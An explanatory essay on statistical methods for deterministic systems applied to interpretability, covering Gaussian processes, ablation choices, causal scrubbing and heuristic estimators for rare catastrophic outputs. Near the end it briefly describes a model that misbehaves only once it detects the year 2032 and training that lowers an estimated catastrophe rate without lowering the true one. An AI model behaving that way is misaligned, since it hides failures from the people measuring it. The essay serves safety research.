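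Now the researcher runs each of the eight inputs ten times. Each repeat gives the same output, but the software counts 80 observations. The ratio rises to 20/(80/77) = 19.25 and the p-value falls below 0.0001. The term is now highly significant, although the repeats added no information. Stepwise regression, which adds and removes terms according to such tests, would drop abc with eight observations and keep it with 80.

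Simpson and colleagues recommend checking the formula on additional runs not used to fit it, and reporting the average and largest errors on those runs. One can also compute the share of variance the formula accounts for, but they warn that a high value "can be deceiving". When additional runs would take too much computation, one can leave out each existing run in turn, refit the formula and predict the missing value. They see no reason to discard a least-squares formula that agrees well with the simulation, as long as nobody makes claims about significance that depend on random error.

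A test can be meaningful again if the inputs are a random sample, because a new sample would give a different coefficient. *Models as Approximations II* gives the rule for such cases as "When regressors are random, they should be treated as random." Buja and colleagues emphasise that the variation in coefficients comes from the combination of misfit and random inputs, even when the outputs contain no error. A formula that fit perfectly would give the same coefficients for every sample large enough to determine them.

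### A deterministic output as a random function

Koehler and Owen (1996), in *Computer Experiments*, explain why someone would use statistics on a program that always returns the same output for the same input. One reason, which they credit to Diaconis, is that being able to compute a function at any point does not amount to understanding it. Another is that people want to know how far a prediction might be from the truth at an input they haven't tried. A probability statement about that error needs a source of randomness, and Koehler and Owen describe two. One is to choose the inputs at random and keep the function fixed, which is the basis for standard errors for circuits and ablation effects. The other is to treat the function as if it had been drawn at random.

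The usual way to do the latter is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions. Before any runs, the value at each input has a normal distribution, and the values at two inputs a distance d apart have a correlation such as

exp(−θd²)

Nearby inputs therefore tend to have similar outputs, and θ controls how quickly the similarity fades with distance. After some runs, only functions that pass through the observed values remain possible. The average of these functions is the prediction, and their spread is the uncertainty. The uncertainty is zero at the inputs already tried and grows with distance from them.

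The uncertainty depends heavily on θ. Suppose the average of the process is known and the program has been run once. At a distance of 0.1 from that run, the remaining standard deviation is 20% of its original value if θ is 2, 57% if θ is 20 and 93% if θ is 100. The program and its observed output are the same in all three cases. Koehler and Owen say that the model serves to make predictions and quantify their uncertainty, and that the true function is not "generated" stochastically.

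Modeling residual errors as a Gaussian process can work well. In a simulation of propane breaking down under heat, Sacks and colleagues added a Gaussian process to a quadratic formula and chose nine inputs to suit it. This reduced the squared prediction error by a factor of 8 to 10 compared with ordinary least squares on a regular grid of nine inputs. Because both the inputs and the method differed, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. In their methane example, the model's predicted error was only about a third of the error they measured at 200 random inputs. They caution that an average over imaginary functions may not properly measure uncertainty about the real one.

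Results also vary with the choice of inputs. Chen, Loeppky and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis Methods for Computer Experiments*, fitted Gaussian processes to 27 runs of a standard test function with eight input variables, then predicted 10,000 outputs. An error of 1 on their scale is no better than always predicting the average of the runs. Adding selected linear terms to the model reduced the error from 0.141 to 0.080. With another set of 27 inputs that was equivalent in theory, the linear terms raised the error from 0.073 to 0.465. Either experiment alone would have supported a confident conclusion, and the two conclusions are opposite. Across several programs, the researchers found that linear terms made little difference or made predictions worse. Comparing two kinds of explanation for a network on a single set of prompts carries the same risk, even though every output is exact.

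Gaussian processes are harder to apply to a language model than to a simulation of burning gas. They need a measure of distance between inputs, and there is no obvious one for texts. The standard calculation also becomes slow with many runs. In an example from Koehler and Owen, running the program takes an hour and fitting the Gaussian process takes a minute. With 24 times as many runs, the program takes a day and the fit takes more than nine days. Running a network on one more prompt usually takes little compute, so sampling inputs at random is often simpler.

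Statisticians also disagree about whether the prediction for a deterministic program should pass exactly through every observed value. Simpson and colleagues think it should, because there is no random error to smooth away. Gramacy and Lee (2010), in *Cases for the nugget in modeling computer experiments*, recommend estimating a nugget, an extra variance at each point like that caused by measurement error. This lets the prediction miss the observed values slightly. They argue that when there are few runs or the assumed correlations are wrong, forcing the curve through every point can distort it elsewhere.

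In one test, they sampled a curve with a sharp local dip at ten random inputs, fitted models with and without a nugget, and checked how much of the true curve lay within the 90% intervals. They repeated this 100 times. With the nugget, the intervals covered close to 90% on average. Without it, coverage was more than 10% too low in three-quarters of the trials, and in one trial it was 6.5%. The advantage was smaller on a function of five inputs, where average coverage was 92% with the nugget and 88% without, about equally far from 90%.

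Gramacy and Lee also describe a program that computes a smooth function and adds a number from a random number generator seeded with the program's input. The program is deterministic, but they call it irrational to force predictions through its outputs when the goal is to learn the smooth function. The nugget is useful there because, in practice, an observer can't use the number added at one input to predict the number added at the next.

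## Treating a determined remainder as random on purpose

Gramacy and Lee chose to model determined numbers as random. Researchers who study networks make the same choice in two situations. To test a claim that a component doesn't matter, they replace its value with its value on another input, drawn at random. To estimate an average they can't compute, they treat two quantities as independent until they find a reason not to.

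### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Every ablation needs a replacement value, and each choice of value involves an assumption. Suppose the correct score for some task is 3a and, according to an explanation of the three-input network, b doesn't matter for this task. A researcher can replace b with zero, its average over all inputs (also zero here), or b′, its value on another randomly drawn input. The table shows the average squared difference between the network's score and 3a.

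| Inputs | Network unchanged | b set to zero or its average | b resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| b independent of a | 2.25 | 1 | 2.25 |
| b always equal to a | 0.25 | 1 | 2.25 |

In the first row, resampling could not have changed the average error. If b was independent of a and c, then so is b′, and every combination of the three values is as likely as before. Individual scores do change; at (+1, +1, +1), for instance, the score falls from 3.5 to 0.5 in half of the draws. In the second row, the network has a low error because b supplies the third a. Resampling breaks the link between b and a, and the error rises ninefold. The claim that b doesn't matter is therefore right only for the first set of inputs, although the network is the same in both rows.

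Setting b to zero in the first row reduces the error because it removes harmful variation. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* objected to zero and mean ablation partly for this reason. People who say that a component doesn't matter usually mean that its activations carry no information relevant to the task, not that a different network without the component would do equally well.

Zero ablation assumes that zero is a neutral value. If the network stored b as 5 + b and a later layer subtracted the 5, setting the stored value to zero would have the same effect as setting b to −5. With a = c = +1, the score would then be −5.5, far outside its normal range.

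Mean ablation avoids this, but it assumes that the rest of the network's output for the average value equals its average output over the real values. That can fail when later steps are nonlinear, such as the conversion of scores to probabilities. At a = +1, replacing b with its average gives "yes" a probability of 88%, the same as the explanation g = 2a, while the true average is 83%. Resampling preserves the 83%, but it assumes that the component's value is independent of everything else that matters for the task.

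Unlike the Gaussian corruption in causal tracing, resampling gives each component a value that it has on some input, but the combination of values can still be new. If b always equals a in the data, half of the resampled runs have b different from a, a combination that the network never otherwise receives. A higher error could then mean that the network relied on a and b being equal, or only that it performs badly on unfamiliar combinations.

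### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing applies resampling to a whole explanation at once. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram of simple steps and states which part of the network carries out each step. In one of Redwood Research's examples, every input contains three numbers. According to the explanation, component A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, and D checks whether either test succeeded. Component C also feeds into D but supposedly doesn't matter. The procedure works backwards from the output:

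1. Draw a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. For D, draw another input on which D's question has the same answer.
3. To compute D, take A from an input that agrees with the one just drawn on whether the first number is above 3. Take B from an input that agrees on the second number, and C from any input at all.
4. To compute A, keep the first number and take the other two from a further random input. Treat B the same way, keeping the second number.
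5. Run the network on this mixture and measure how well its output fits the reference input.

The researcher repeats this many times and averages the results. If the explanation is right, the average should match that of the untouched network. The procedure randomises everything the explanation leaves out. The procedure also randomises everything about the included parts except the answers to the stated questions. For A, the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) are interchangeable.

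Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. A score of 100% means the loss equals the original network's, and 0% means it equals the loss with shuffled labels. Redwood named three attention heads that deliver the important information, then described how they compute it. The scrubbed network scored 88% with a description of two of the heads, 84% with a description of the third instead, and 72% with both descriptions. The full explanation could combine 51 inputs in a single run, so there were many more places where it could go wrong.

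A second test concerned induction, in which a language model that has seen A followed by B predicts B the next time it sees A. A simple explanation of the heads involved scored 35%. A revised explanation that let information flow through more paths, for example by allowing the heads to compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, scored 86%.

A low score means the network used some relation that the explanation left to chance, but it doesn't show which one. A high score is harder to interpret, because resampling can also remove relations that hurt the network's performance. Suppose the correct score is 2a and c always equals a, so that b and 0.5abc reinforce each other and, as before, the average squared error is 2.25. If the two terms come from separate random inputs, they no longer reinforce each other, and the error falls to 1.25. The scrubbed network then does better than the real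 one because the explanation missed the relation between the two terms.

Redwood Research describes this problem and proposes an adversary who is allowed to make the explanation more specific in whatever way changes the result most. In the example, the adversary would add that both terms depend on b, and the error would return to 2.25. If b always equals a in the data, however, a component that reads b passes every test for a component that reads a, and an adversary restricted to the same data could not fix this.

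The group gave up interpretability research a few months after publishing the work. In a later review of it, one author still considered the metric the most reasonable one available, but described the main contribution as negative results about interpretability. The author suspected that few others had adopted the method partly because it makes explanations look bad. Someone replied that it had been used successfully on very small models, including networks that do modular arithmetic.

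### Random masks and the worst mask

Random ablation can also help produce an explanation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, mainly by researchers at Goodfire, splits each of a network's weight matrices into many simple pieces. A second network estimates how important each piece is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each piece by a mask, which is a number between the piece's importance and 1, so less important pieces can be weakened more. The original network's predictions should stay nearly the same for every permitted combination of masks.

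Nobody can try every combination, so an earlier version of the method drew the masks uniformly at random. The 2026 version adds masks that an optimiser chose to do as much damage as possible.

Suppose that 100 supposedly unimportant pieces contribute to a score, half of them adding 0.1 and half subtracting 0.1.

| Masks on the 100 pieces | Change in the score |
|---|---|
| All zero (every piece removed) | 0 |
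| Uniformly random between 0 and 1 | Typically about 0.3 |
| Worst case (only the positive pieces removed) | 5 |

Random masks are independent, so their effects mostly cancel, and they would practically never produce a change of even 2. Testing only random masks therefore assumes that the errors in the unimportant pieces won't add up in the same direction, much as an average-case estimate does. The worst mask corresponds to the worst case in a compact proof.

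The 2026 method would count many of these pieces as important, because one can remove all of them together but not an arbitrary selection. By this demanding standard, a piece may count as important because of a combination that never arises in use, since the network itself never applies the worst mask.

The team applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Under standard training objectives, the method achieved a better trade-off between the number of active pieces and reconstruction accuracy than transcoders did. The pieces were about as interpretable as transcoder features. As a further check, the team used its understanding of some pieces to rewrite by hand how the model predicts emoticons. A successful edit is good evidence for the pieces it involves but doesn't test the rest of the decomposition.

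### Independent until there is a reason to think otherwise

Resampling makes two quantities independent by force. A calculation can simply assume that they are. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose a default for estimating the average of a product when one knows nothing about how X and Y are related:

E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y]

E[X] is the average of X. The estimate is open to revision as soon as someone notices a relation.

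Mathematicians already reason this way about primes, although chance plays no part in whether a number is prime. About 1/ln N of the numbers near N are prime, so they say that a number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If they treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, the probability that both hold is about 1/(ln N)². This predicts about one pair of primes that differ by 2 between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four.

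Christiano and colleagues separate two ways such an estimate can be wrong. One is what they call chance, such as finding four pairs instead of one, and the estimated probabilities allow for it. The other is a relation that nobody has noticed, which the probabilities don't allow for. The same reasoning predicts about as many prime pairs that differ by 1, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. For pairs that differ by 2, the known relations raise the estimate by about 30%.

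The method carries over to networks. Suppose unit U is active when a and b are both +1, and unit V is active when b and c are both +1. Each is active on a quarter of the inputs, so multiplying gives

1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16

as the chance that both are active. Then someone notices that both units read b. If b is +1, which happens half the time, each unit is active with a probability of 1/2, and the two are now independent because a and c are. The corrected chance is

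1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8

The difference is exactly the covariance of U and V (with 1 for active and 0 for inactive), since E[UV] = E[U]E[V] + Cov(U, V). In a similar circuit of logic gates from the paper, the default gives a 30/64 (47%) chance that the output is 1. The true chance is 25%, because two gates share an input.

Covariances don't capture every relation among the inputs. Suppose c always equals ab. Any two of the three inputs are still independent, so all the covariances are zero and the estimate for the average of abc is zero. But abc is now always 1, which raises the network's average score from 0 to 0.5. Only a term that involves all three inputs can correct the estimate.

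### What a good estimator should do

Christiano and colleagues want to turn this style of reasoning into an algorithm. Their heuristic estimator would take a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess. A proof checker works similarly, but stays neutral until it has a complete proof. They list six properties an estimator should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should be the sum of its estimates, and irrelevant arguments should not change its answer. They knew of no estimator with all six. Their own attempt for logic circuits often produced "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

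In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) add that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. These digits are determined, but before any are computed, a sensible guess is 4.5 for each, or 90 in total. Computing the first digit, a 5, changes the guess to 90.5. Once all twenty are computed, the total is exactly 78. At every stage, the expected value of the next correction should be zero, because the estimator should already have made any correction it could predict.

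As with Gaussian processes for computer simulations, the probabilities here describe what an observer has not yet worked out.

The new condition resembles least squares, which leaves no correlation between the residual and the terms in the fit. But the condition is hard to meet in general. For the average product of several jointly normal variables, the 2024 paper shows that even a linear estimator with this kind of guarantee is #P-hard to compute, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

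### Comparisons with sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* set the goal of finding an estimator that, given a suitable explanation of any network's structure, is at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. The centre, whose researchers wrote the 2022 paper, mainly wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each holding on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability that all three hold is 10⁻¹⁸. Finding one case by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs, whereas estimating the probability of each condition separately would take a few million (more for a precise estimate).

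Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, met the target for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. An MLP is a plain network of fully connected layers. They held each network's weights fixed and estimated its average output over normally distributed inputs. Without running the network, their method calculates how each layer changes the means and covariances of the activations and, if desired, relations among three or four neurons at a time. It treats all higher-order relations as absent, apart from some corrections.

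The corrections concern neurons that appear more than once in the same term. In a wide random network, the covariance between two different neurons is small and shrinks as the layers get wider, but a neuron's covariance with itself doesn't shrink. Without the corrections, the error no longer fell as the layers got wider.

With 256 neurons per layer and equal computation, the best versions of the method had about a thousandth of the squared error of sampling for two hidden layers, and between a tenth and a hundredth for four. With eight hidden layers, including relations among four neurons made the method worse than sampling. These comparisons measure computation in arithmetic operations. The method often took longer to run than sampling because the team had not optimised the software.

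The method also worked well for rare events. One test estimated how often a value in the last hidden layer exceeded 3, and the compute budget allowed sampling to use 5,695 inputs. Sampling is worse than guessing zero when an event is rarer than about one in 5,695. The new method had a typical error of less than 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that.

Random weights make this an unusually favourable case, because they were not selected to produce relations among many neurons. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes experiments on trained language models with one to four layers. Estimates based on the models' activations beat plain sampling at finding the probability of rare outputs, and importance sampling did better still. Importance sampling draws more of the inputs that might cause such an output and corrects for this afterwards, so it finds real cases without assuming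 independence.

### Rare inputs and coordinated terms

These estimates presume independence, which can be accurate on ordinary inputs and fail on the few where an error would matter most. Suppose a score is the sum of 100 terms, each 0.1 or −0.1, and a score above 5 is dangerous. If the signs are independent, this happens on about one input in 11 million. Now suppose that on one input in a thousand all the signs agree, half the time all positive and half the time all negative. The average score is still zero, and the correlation between any two terms is only 0.001, but the score is above 5 on one input in 2,000.

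| Method | Estimated chance of a score above 5 |
|---|---|
| All signs independent | 1 in 11 million |
| Normal distribution with the correct covariances | About 1 in a million |
| True value | 1 in 2,000 |

Sampling 10,000 inputs would find about five such cases, so sampling is far better here than either estimate. The estimate for the three catastrophe conditions is just as fragile. If the conditions always occur together, the probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

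Christiano and colleagues don't claim that the default is safe without a search for relations, and they say their probabilities leave out relations nobody has noticed. According to the Alignment Research Center, a discrepancy too large to be chance must have a cause in the network's structure, such as several parts that reuse the same input, and the explanation has to point it out. On this view, an explanation is incomplete if its estimate is still worse than sampling. I think this correctly defines a complete explanation, but it doesn't help someone decide whether the explanation they have is complete.

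They can check by sampling when an event occurs on one input in 2,000, but usually not when it occurs on one in a billion. The centre most wants an alternative to sampling for these rarer events. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a failure may be too rare to find beforehand but become common later.

More arguments don't always bring the estimate closer to the truth either. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A valid proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2. Christiano and colleagues accept that someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find them.

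Training could act as such a search. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan in which developers would train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophic behaviour is acceptably low. This rewards weights that reduce the estimate, whether or not they reduce the true rate, so the plan requires an estimator that is robust to adversaries.

Ordinary training already causes difficulties because it can make a few particular relations among many neurons important, and the method cannot identify them, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a summary of the 2026 results. The proposed remedy is a list of relations to track, which a second algorithm would update after every training step. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues similarly suggest dividing the weights into a structured part selected by training and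 a random part, and presuming independence only for the random part. Nobody has yet made this work for trained networks in general. The centre's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. The centre would consider it "a major research breakthrough" to produce an estimate as good as sampling's for most of the larger ones, including one with 432 parameters.
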